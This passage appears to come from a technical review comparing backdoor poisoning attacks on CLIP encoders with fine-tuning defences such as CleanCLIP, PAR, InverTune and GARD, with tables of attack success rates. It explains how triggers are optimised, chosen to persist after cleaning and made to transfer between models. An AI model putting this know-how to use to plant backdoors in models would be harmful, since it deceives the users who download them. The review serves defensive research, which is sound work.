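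The new attack mixes the target label into the image's original caption instead of replacing the caption, so image and text still partly match. Its trigger looks like a QR code, and QR codes appear in many ordinary photographs. The attack selects which images to poison and pulls triggered images into a tighter cluster near the target class. An attacker who controls training can also steer the weights towards a flat region of the loss, where small changes to them have little effect on the backdoor.

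*BadCLIP++* reports what happened as these parts were added, for a ResNet-50 with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000.

| Version of the attack | ASR before cleaning | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original BadCLIP | 98.81% | 89.60% |
| With mixed captions | 63.22% | 23.95% |
| With a more tightly clustered trigger | 91.82% | 66.23% |
| With selected images | 98.92% | 81.13% |
| With training steered to a flat region | 99.99% | 99.98% |

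The less conspicuous captions made the backdoor much weaker. Changing the trigger and the choice of images restored its initial strength, but it was still easier to clean than the original BadCLIP. The ASR after CleanCLIP rose above 89.60% only when the attacker controlled training. The near-perfect persistence in the last row is therefore a risk with republished checkpoints.

An attacker who can only add image-text pairs to a web scrape might still use an optimised trigger. *BadCLIP++* used poisoned images prepared against CLIP's ResNet-50 to poison other models without further optimisation. The original BadCLIP reached an attack success rate of 89.26% on ViT-B/32 under a linear probe, compared with 0.05% for the standard noise patch. The attacker may therefore need access to some CLIP model, but not to the one the victim trains.

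A trigger that survives cleaning can still fail in physical tests. In these tests, the original BadCLIP's attack success rate was 0%, compared with 17.86% for the ordinary noise patch and 65.03% for BadCLIP++. BadCLIP's optimised patch may depend on exact pixel values that printing and photographing change.

Some kinds of cleaning do work against the original BadCLIP. CleanerCLIP, a variant of CleanCLIP that makes finer changes to the meaning of captions, reduced its attack success rate (ASR) to 1.61%. But CleanerCLIP did worse than CleanCLIP against the noise patch, leaving an ASR of 38.77% compared with 17.13%. Neither method was better against both attacks, so we can only say how persistent a backdoor is against a particular kind of cleaning.

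### Why do papers disagree about the same attack?

Three groups have applied CleanCLIP to poisoned versions of OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder. Their results are close for the noise triggers but differ more for the other two attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after cleaning.

| Trigger | Bansal and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | *BadCLIP++* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 17% | 14.5% | 17.13% |
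| Noise overlay | not reported | 19.5% | 18.43% |
| WaNet | not reported | 0.0% | 14.24% |
| BadCLIP | not reported | 40.1% | 89.60% |

The two groups each poisoned their own WaNet models, so the backdoors may have differed. The cleaned model in *BadCLIP++* also kept two more points of clean accuracy, which may mean its cleaning was gentler.

The BadCLIP result is harder to explain. Singh and colleagues used the poisoned model released with the attack, so both groups started from the same weights. Clean accuracy after cleaning was also nearly identical, at 53.8% and about 54.0%, whereas more aggressive cleaning by one group would normally have lowered it.

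The higher figure, 89.6%, appears in two papers but is probably a single measurement. Singh and colleagues attribute it to the original 2024 paper. *BadCLIP++*, which has the same lead author as the original, gives 89.60% with the same clean accuracy, so it likely reused the earlier result.

A gap of almost 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The results of Singh and colleagues' own cleaning method had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across three runs on BadCLIP. This doesn't directly measure how much CleanCLIP's results vary, but they would have to vary far more to produce such a gap.

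This leaves the cleaning settings as the most plausible cause. Singh and colleagues write that BadCLIP also tuned CleanCLIP, but they don't list the settings behind the 89.6%, so their comparison can't show which setting made the difference. Their experiments with the striped patch show that settings can change the ASR with little change in clean accuracy, since two runs had almost the same accuracy but ASRs of 33.0% and 16.8%. That difference is only a third of the one to be explained.

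Singh and colleagues tuned their settings on the striped patch, not on BadCLIP, so they didn't get the 40.1% by fitting the defence to BadCLIP. Their result shows that CleanCLIP can remove more than half of BadCLIP's effect. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Antidote* that defences that fine-tune the whole model give only marginal protection against the strongest attacks. That claim fits the 89.6% but is too pessimistic if the 40.1% holds up.

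Results also vary with the choice of clean data. *BadCLIP++* cleaned the original BadCLIP model with pairs from MSCOCO or SBU Captions and then tested caption retrieval. The target ranked first for 58.90% of triggered images after cleaning with MSCOCO, and for 98.53% after cleaning with SBU Captions. The two tests also used different retrieval sets, so the clean data may not account for the whole difference.

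Published results for BadCLIP differ on linear probes as well as on cleaning. The 2024 paper reports an ASR of 99.14% for a linear probe on ImageNet, while the 2026 paper reports 76.00% for the same attack under the same kind of test. Clean accuracy is about 64% in both.

Optimised triggers also lose much of their apparent advantage when they are compared with structured ones. In Singh and colleagues' tests on the ResNet-50, BadCLIP's ASR after cleaning was 40.1%, lower than that of all four structured triggers. BadCLIP used a poisoning rate of only 0.3%, compared with 0.5% for the others, but the striped patch still had an ASR of about 40% after cleaning when its rate was 0.25%. On the ViT-B/32, Singh and colleagues optimised a BadCLIP patch themselves and poisoned the model with their ordinary recipe, not BadCLIP's training procedure. CleanCLIP reduced that patch's ASR from 95.0% to 19.6%,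 while the striped patch, which requires no access to any model, still had an ASR of 86.8%. The difference in training may explain part of the BadCLIP patch's weakness.

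## Which newer fine-tuning methods remove more, and what do they cost?

Newer methods usually remove more of a backdoor than CleanCLIP but lose some clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues proposed PAR in the same paper as their structured triggers, and one of those triggers, a striped patch, still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 42.4% after PAR. The published ASRs for InverTune and GARD, both from 2026, are mostly near zero, but those tests include no triggers made of stripes, triangles or text.

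### Pushing embeddings away from the poisoned model

PAR is short for "Perturb and Recover". The defender keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and trains a second copy on clean pairs, so that its embeddings move away from the frozen ones. Let $f_I$ be the scaled image embedding of the model in training and $f_I^P$ that of the frozen model. For a batch of $B$ clean pairs, the average squared distance between the two is

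$$S_I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left\|f_I(I_j) - f_I^P(I_j)\right\|^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\cos\left(f_I(I_j),\, f_I^P(I_j)\right)$$

$S_T$ is the same quantity for the captions. The perturbation term includes each distance only while it is at or below a threshold $\rho$, and PAR subtracts this term from the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{1}[S_I \leq \rho]\,S_I + \mathbf{1}[S_T \leq \rho]\,S_T\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}}$$

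Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}$ therefore increases both distances until they exceed $\rho$. After that, only the contrastive loss has an effect, and it restores the match between images and captions.

Singh and colleagues set $\rho$ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08 between a clean image's old and new embeddings. This is a very large move, since the two embeddings are slightly more than 90° apart.

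They tracked the process on a ResNet-50 with the text overlay. The contrastive loss rose quickly while the embeddings were moving, then fell once the distances reached the threshold. The ASR dropped during the move and kept dropping afterwards. The perturbation term became active again whenever a batch's embeddings drifted back towards those of the poisoned model.

The loss alone doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears. Suppose training rotated the image and caption embeddings together by about 94 degrees. The distances would pass the threshold, but every similarity between an image and a caption would stay the same, including the one between a triggered image and the banana caption. Each encoder ends in a linear projection, so training could produce this rotation by changing just two matrices. Training evidently does more than rotate the embeddings, since most of the backdoors became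 weaker, but only experiments can show how much more.

PAR removed more of the backdoor than the CleanCLIP runs in the same paper, even though its learning rates allowed less total change to the weights. Given the stated batch sizes, PAR's learning rates add up to about 0.011 over a run, compared with 0.049 for CleanCLIP. The direction of the weight change must therefore matter as well as its size.

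### How much survives PAR?

The ASRs below come from poisoned versions of OpenAI's CLIP, cleaned with 250,000 pairs from CC3M. Classification is zero-shot on ImageNet, and retrieval is the top-five MSCOCO test described earlier.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, classification | ResNet-50, retrieval | ViT-B/32, classification | ViT-B/32, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 6.3% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
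| Striped patch | 42.4% | 20.9% | 50.1% | 51.6% |
| Noise overlay | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Striped overlay | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Triangle overlay | 10.3% | 24.1% | 15.9% | 91.5% |
| Text overlay | 18.1% | 11.4% | 37.3% | 45.4% |
| WaNet | 0.0% | 2.3% | not tested | not tested |
| BadCLIP patch | 30.4% | 31.2% | 18.2% | 27.1% |

PAR removed backdoors at least as well as CleanCLIP in every setting, with similar clean accuracy. PAR's advantage was largest in classification for the triangle overlay on ViT-B/32, where CleanCLIP had left an ASR of 91.4%. Patches were harder for PAR to remove than overlays of the same pattern, as they had been for CleanCLIP when clean data were scarce.

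On the poisoned ResNet-50, clean accuracy fell from about 57% to 53%. Accuracy fell about as much, from 59.6% to 54.3%, when Singh and colleagues applied PAR to OpenAI's original, unpoisoned ResNet-50. A user who can't tell whether a downloaded model has a backdoor would lose about this much accuracy either way.

PAR's improvement over CleanCLIP comes partly from its loss and partly from its learning-rate schedule. With its own schedule, PAR had an ASR of 42.4% for the striped patch and 0.1% for the striped overlay. When Singh and colleagues ran PAR with CleanCLIP's schedule, these rates were 51.5% and 25.4%, still lower than CleanCLIP's.

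How well PAR removes a backdoor also depends on how the training images are altered, although Singh and colleagues describe it as unbiased towards any kind of trigger. PAR adds random noise to half of the images and blanks out a small square in half of them. The striped overlay still had an ASR of 18.7% when PAR used only the squares, but 0.2% when it used only the noise. The stripes make up 3% of each pixel value, so an encoder that learns to ignore much stronger noise may well ignore them too.

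The results for larger models are harder to compare. On ViT-L/14, PAR removed the striped-patch backdoor completely and reduced the text overlay's ASR to 17.0%, while CleanCLIP left both ASRs above 83%. But PAR lowered accuracy by about 8 points, compared with 5 for CleanCLIP, so some of the difference may come from harsher training. On SigLIP, the two methods had similar accuracy, and PAR left ASRs of 36.6% for the striped patch and 30.9% for the text overlay.

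PAR also reduced a Blended backdoor's success rate from 91.3% to 0.0% in the one encoder that Singh and colleagues trained from scratch on poisoned data. Accuracy did not fall, but the encoder had classified only about 6% of ImageNet images correctly before PAR.

### The threshold and the clean pairs

A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor and lowers accuracy. Singh and colleagues chose 2.15 because it gave about the same clean accuracy as CleanCLIP on the ResNet-50 with the striped patch, then used it for every CLIP encoder and trigger. On that ResNet-50, higher thresholds brought the ASR close to zero. The trade-off was less favourable on ViT-B/32:

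| Threshold | Striped patch: ASR | Clean accuracy | Triangle overlay: ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 50.1% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 54.9% |
| 2.25 | 44.2% | 53.4% | 14.7% | 54.4% |
| 2.3 | 40.6% | 52.3% | 12.1% | 53.8% |

Giving up two more points of accuracy lowered the ASR of the striped patch by only about ten points.

The amount of clean data made a larger difference. With 50,000 pairs instead of 250,000, the striped patch on the ResNet-50 kept an ASR of 76.8%, and clean accuracy was lower, at 48.4%. Removing the striped overlay took less data, and its ASR was already down to 0.5% with 100,000 pairs.

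Someone has to make sure that those pairs are clean, which is expensive. Singh and colleagues therefore also tried SynthCLIP, a dataset of captions with images from a text-to-image model. These are the results for ViT-B/32:

| Trigger | Cleaning data | ASR, classification | Clean accuracy | ASR, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 real pairs | 50.1% | 54.4% | 53.5% |
| Striped patch | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9% | 50.0% | 22.6% |
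| Striped patch | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Text overlay | 250,000 real pairs | 37.3% | 56.1% | 45.4% |
| Text overlay | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 5.9% | 49.5% | 15.1% |
| Text overlay | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 5.2% | 49.3% | 11.0% |

Synthetic pairs removed more of both backdoors but lowered ImageNet accuracy by another four to seven points. Retrieval on clean images was about as good as with real pairs, or slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to SynthCLIP's better captions. The stronger cleaning fits the earlier account of forgetting, since the synthetic images are unfamiliar to the encoder. It may also just reflect a different point on the trade-off between ASR and accuracy, because no run with real pairs has an accuracy as low as 50%. On the ResNet-50, where Singh and colleagues varied the threshold for both kinds of data, the two curves were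 similar and the synthetic pairs gave slightly lower accuracy.

PAR still removes most of a backdoor when a few of the cleaning pairs are poisoned. When 50 of the 250,000 pairs had images with the striped overlay, PAR reduced that backdoor's success rate on the ResNet-50 from 95.6% to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when the data were clean.

### When classification and retrieval disagree

After PAR, the triangle overlay on ViT-B/32 had an ASR of 15.9% in classification but 91.5% in retrieval. The same model therefore seems mostly cleaned when tested on classification, even though the backdoor seems almost intact in retrieval.

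The conditions for a successful attack differ between the two tests. In classification, the banana caption must score higher than the captions for 999 other classes. In retrieval, one of several banana captions must rank in the top five among the MSCOCO captions. Suppose a triggered photo has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of a banana" and 0.27 with "a photo of a jigsaw puzzle". The attack fails in classification. In retrieval, if no MSCOCO caption is about jigsaw puzzles, a caption about bananas on a plate may easily reach the top five.

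The lenient top-five rule doesn't fully explain the result. Singh and colleagues also found that the cleaned model ranked a correct caption first for 43.4% of clean images but only 2.1% of images with triangles. For the striped overlay, the figures were 39.9% and 36.6%. So the triangles still replaced most of what the encoder recognised in the image. Raising the threshold didn't help, with a retrieval ASR of 94.0% at 2.25 and 89.2% at 2.3.

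Wang and colleagues also found a gap between classification and retrieval when they tested PAR. On a ViT-B/32 with a BadCLIP backdoor, PAR left an ASR of 19.59% in classification and 99.34% in retrieval. For a yellow patch, the ASR was higher in classification (41.16%) than in retrieval (0.76%), though that backdoor had reached only 53.38% in retrieval before cleaning. A low ASR on one task is therefore weak evidence that a cleaned encoder is safe for a different use.

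### Estimating the trigger first

PAR and CleanCLIP train on clean images without information about the trigger. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, 2026) first estimates the target and the trigger, then trains the encoder to ignore the estimated trigger.

The first step uses a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single change that makes a model misclassify most of the images it appears on. The defender optimises a perturbation $r$ to push images away from their true caption $T_y$ and towards any wrong one:

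$$r^* = \arg\max_r\ \text{mean}_x\left[\max_{k \neq y}\cos\left(f_I(x+r),\, T_k\right) - \cos\left(f_I(x+r),\, T_y\right)\right]$$

The objective doesn't include the target label, but in a backdoored encoder the easiest wrong class to reach tends to be the attacker's. To identify that class, the defender adds $r^*$ to a set of images and picks the class whose share of the predictions grows most. For a BadCLIP model with "mushroom" as the target, predictions of that class rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000 images. The margin was much narrower for WaNet, where "mushroom" gained 26.38 percentage points and "agaric", a kind of mushroom, gained 25.99.

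Sun and colleagues also give a proof that the perturbation will lead to the target class, but the proof assumes most of its conclusion. Its premises are that the trigger shifts every image embedding by about the same vector, and that moving along this vector is the most efficient way to reach a wrong caption.

In the second step, the defender reconstructs a trigger for the suspected class. A mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ turn each clean image $x$ into $m \odot t + (1-m) \odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The optimisation pulls the altered image towards the target caption and penalises large masks, visible changes and large shifts of the image embedding. The reconstructed trigger need not look like the attacker's. Across six attacks, the reconstructed triggers reached ASRs between 76% and 91%, slightly below those of the original triggers.

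In the last step, the defender compares activations on clean images with those on images carrying the reconstructed trigger, selects the layers with unusually large differences, and groups their neurons into two clusters. Training then updates only the more sensitive cluster. One loss term makes its activations the same with and without the trigger, and another keeps image-caption similarities close to those of the original model. This training takes 200 updates on a single batch of 64 images, though the whole procedure uses 50,000 ImageNet images.

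Sun and colleagues report that in their own tests of InverTune on a ResNet-50, ASRs were between 0.02% and 0.49% for five attacks, including BadCLIP, and 1.02% for BadEncoder. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points in the first five models and rose in the BadEncoder model. On an unpoisoned encoder, InverTune lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, far less than PAR did, because it found no consistent target and no working trigger to train against.

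The result depends on both the reconstruction and the choice of target. When Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction and trained against the universal perturbation instead, BadCLIP kept an ASR of 54.33%, compared with 0.49% with it. Replacing the target "mushroom" with "agaric" still gave an ASR of only 0.97%, but replacing it with an unrelated class, "bee", gave 78.88%.

Wang and colleagues showed that InverTune can fail when its first step picks the wrong target. Its perturbation is a patch, so it may miss a backdoor whose trigger covers the whole image. When they gave a BadCLIP model such a trigger, the first step picked "screen" instead of "banana", and the full procedure left an ASR of 72.62%. When they supplied the correct target by hand, the ASR was 3.45%. For BadVision, another whole-image attack, the first step picked "maraca" instead of "mushroom" and the ASR stayed at 55.70%.

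### Searching for the encoder's weak points

CleanCLIP alters its training images in a fixed set of ways and works best on triggers that resemble those alterations. Wang and colleagues' method, GARD, instead searches for the alterations that most disturb the current encoder, without estimating a target or a trigger.

For each clean image $x$, the training code looks for two changes. One is a faint change $\delta$ to the whole image, limited to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel:

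$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255}\left[1 - \cos\left(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_I(x)\right)\right]$$

The other is a 32 × 32 patch in the centre of the image, which the code optimises in the same way. Each search takes six steps. The encoder then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_g + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g$ and $\mathcal{L}_p$ are the average values of one minus the cosine between an altered image and its original, for the whole-image change and the patch. The code holds the original's embedding fixed in these terms, so the altered image has to move. It then repeats the search on the updated encoder.

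Wang and colleagues cleaned the encoders with 20,000 labelled ImageNet images, 20 per class, with captions such as "a photo of a dog". The zero-shot ASR on ImageNet fell below 1% for all six attacks on both encoders, ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50. They tested retrieval only on ViT-B/32, after cleaning it with 20,000 CC3M pairs. The retrieval ASR was below 1% for four attacks, 1.88% for BadCLIP and 2.56% for SIG.

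GARD's ImageNet accuracy figures somewhat understate how much clean performance it loses. On ViT-B/32, ImageNet accuracy changed by between +0.4 and −2.5 points, but the cleaning data were ImageNet images with captions much like those in the test, and training on them with the contrastive loss alone raised accuracy by two points. Clean performance on MSCOCO retrieval fell by about two to eight points. On the ResNet-50, even ImageNet accuracy fell by up to six points.

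GARD needs both searches. Without the whole-image change, BadVision kept an ASR of 36.63%, and without the patch, BadCLIP kept 99.84%. GARD therefore depends less on the trigger's form than CleanCLIP does, but it still relies on one of its two kinds of change exposing the backdoor. The trigger itself can exceed the search's limits. The usual noise overlay changes pixels by far more than the 8 levels the search allows, and GARD still reduced its ASR to 0.01%. GARD could plausibly work against stripes or triangles too, but the experiments don't include them.

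Contaminated cleaning data are a more serious weakness. Adding one BadCLIP image with the target label to the 20,000 clean ones raised the ASR after cleaning from 0.82% to 19.03%. Two such images raised it to 68.68%, and five to 83.08%, while clean accuracy stayed at 60% to 61%. PAR tolerated a higher share of poisoned pairs, 50 in 250,000, although that test used the easier striped overlay as its trigger. Wang and colleagues argue that a defender can check a small dataset carefully, which is reasonable for 20,000 images, but the check has to be almost perfect.

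GARD doesn't need clean examples of the target class. When Wang and colleagues removed all 20, the ASR for BadCLIP was 0.03%. But a reasonable number of images overall is still necessary, since BadVision had an ASR of 87.59% when GARD used 1,000 images instead of 20,000. That run presumably also had a twentieth as many weight updates.

### Other ways to choose the training data

CleanerCLIP, a variant of CleanCLIP with finer caption changes, did well against BadCLIP but poorly against the noise patch in the earlier *BadCLIP++* results. Sun and colleagues found the reverse on a ResNet-50, where BadCLIP attacks still succeeded 21.16% of the time after CleanerCLIP and noise-patch attacks 3.87%. Sun's group did not help develop CleanerCLIP, while *BadCLIP++* shares an author with the CleanerCLIP paper. On ViT-B/32, BadCLIP's success rate after CleanerCLIP was 64.60%.

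*Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (Kuang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same link between adversarial perturbations and backdoors as InverTune. According to Sun and colleagues, the method optimises a universal perturbation and then trains the model to unlearn its effect, without reconstructing a trigger. They call its performance unsatisfactory but don't include it in their comparison. Their ablation without the reconstruction step suggests why it might fall short. Singh and colleagues reject the method because they say it assumes prior knowledge of the trigger, which is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' description.

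EftCLIP, introduced in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025), tries to make cleaning more efficient by choosing the clean pairs more carefully. It compares the labels that a poisoned CLIP model gives an image with the objects that FastSAM, an image segmentation model, finds in it. If CLIP labels an image "umbrella" but neither FastSAM nor CLIP's own labels for the separate image regions confirm it, "umbrella" becomes a suspected target. The real objects in such images form a list of affected labels, and the fine-tuning set includes more clean pairs with those labels. EftCLIP then fine-tunes the model as CleanCLIP does.

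The comparison detected 87.4% to 90.1% of the backdoor samples in tests with 500 or 1,000 such samples. It can reveal a backdoor only if some of the defender's images carry the trigger, because a poisoned model labels clean images normally. PAR, InverTune and GARD don't need images with the trigger. EftCLIP also uses CleanCLIP's altered images, so it probably has the same difficulty with structured triggers.

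### Do the results hold up in other hands?

Three groups have now measured defences against BadCLIP on the same types of encoder. The table gives the zero-shot ASR on ImageNet after cleaning.

| Method and encoder | Singh and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR, ResNet-50 | 30.4% | 17.78% | 2.50% |
| PAR, ViT-B/32 | 18.2% | 76.37% | 19.59% |
| InverTune, ResNet-50 | not tested | 0.49% | 6.06% |
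| InverTune, ViT-B/32 | not tested | 0.17% | 4.70% |

InverTune performed somewhat worse when another group tested it but still removed most of the backdoor. PAR's results vary much more. Sun and colleagues could not reproduce its published performance with their larger set of 500,000 pairs, so they started the learning rate at a tenth of the original value. Wang and colleagues adopted the same change.

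That leaves the gap between 76.37% and 19.59% on ViT-B/32 unexplained, because both groups used the same number of pairs, the same changed learning rates and the same target, "mushroom". The poisoned models may differ, since Sun and colleagues used BadCLIP's own training procedure, while Wang and colleagues describe adding an optimised patch to 1,500 images and training on the resulting pairs. An attacker who controls the training can make a backdoor harder to remove, as the results in *BadCLIP++* also suggest.

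The target label also affects how well PAR works. Sun and colleagues found that on a ResNet-50, PAR left an attack success rate of 11.72% when the target was "ski" and 36.07% when it was "lemon", while InverTune left between 1% and 2% for both.

Some of GARD's lead over PAR comes from GARD's accuracy with little data. When Wang and colleagues gave every method the same 20,000 ImageNet images, BadCLIP still succeeded 99.86% of the time after PAR, and the yellow patch 97.95%. The comparison is fair for a defender with few images, but PAR was designed for a much larger set.

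| | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 250,000 image-caption pairs, real or synthetic | 50,000 images and a list of candidate classes | 20,000 labelled images |
| Main assumption | a large enough move breaks the backdoor | an adversarial patch reveals the target | a faint overall change or a patch exposes the backdoor |
| Time on one RTX 4090, as measured by Wang and colleagues | 148 minutes, with 500,000 pairs | 93 minutes | 43 minutes |
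| Tested on stripes, triangles and text | yes | no | no |
| Tested against an attacker who knew the method | only by poisoning again | two attacks | two attacks |
| Tested by another group | two groups | one group | none known |

The tests of InverTune and GARD include SIG, a faint wave pattern that is the closest of their triggers to an overlay of stripes. SIG is not an easy trigger to remove: PAR left it at 22.94% in Sun and colleagues' tests and 43.16% on Wang and colleagues' ViT-B/32. InverTune and GARD both did far better against it, but SIG's waves are broad and smooth, unlike the one-pixel stripes that survived PAR best.

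### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a user will clean the model can prepare for it. In one such test of PAR, Singh and colleagues cleaned a model backdoored with the striped overlay, poisoned it again and cleaned it a second time. The second cleaning cut the ASR from 98.0% to 0.1%, so pushing the model away from its second poisoned state didn't return it to the first. Accuracy fell from 53.7% to 48.2%, about as much as in the first round. This attacker didn't try to make the backdoor resistant to PAR. In a more demanding test, the attacker would train the backdoor to survive a large movement of the embeddings, perhaps by exploiting the rotation described above.

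Sun and colleagues trained two BadCLIP backdoors to resist trigger reconstruction. In the version that resisted better, the reconstructed trigger reached an ASR of only 63.51%, but training against it still reduced the real trigger's ASR to 0.01%. Neither attack tried to hide the target label, and identifying that label is the step that failed in Wang and colleagues' tests with whole-image triggers.

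Wang and colleagues tried two strategies against GARD, each with BadCLIP and BadVision. In one, the attacker regularly cleaned a copy of the model during poisoning and trained the backdoor to survive the cleaning. In the other, the attacker trained the encoder to respond less to the changes that GARD searches for. After the full defence, the ASR was below 1% in all four cases. But the first attacker simulated only two cleaning updates at a time, while the full defence makes about 3,100. Training a backdoor to survive two updates gives little reason to expect it to survive thousands.
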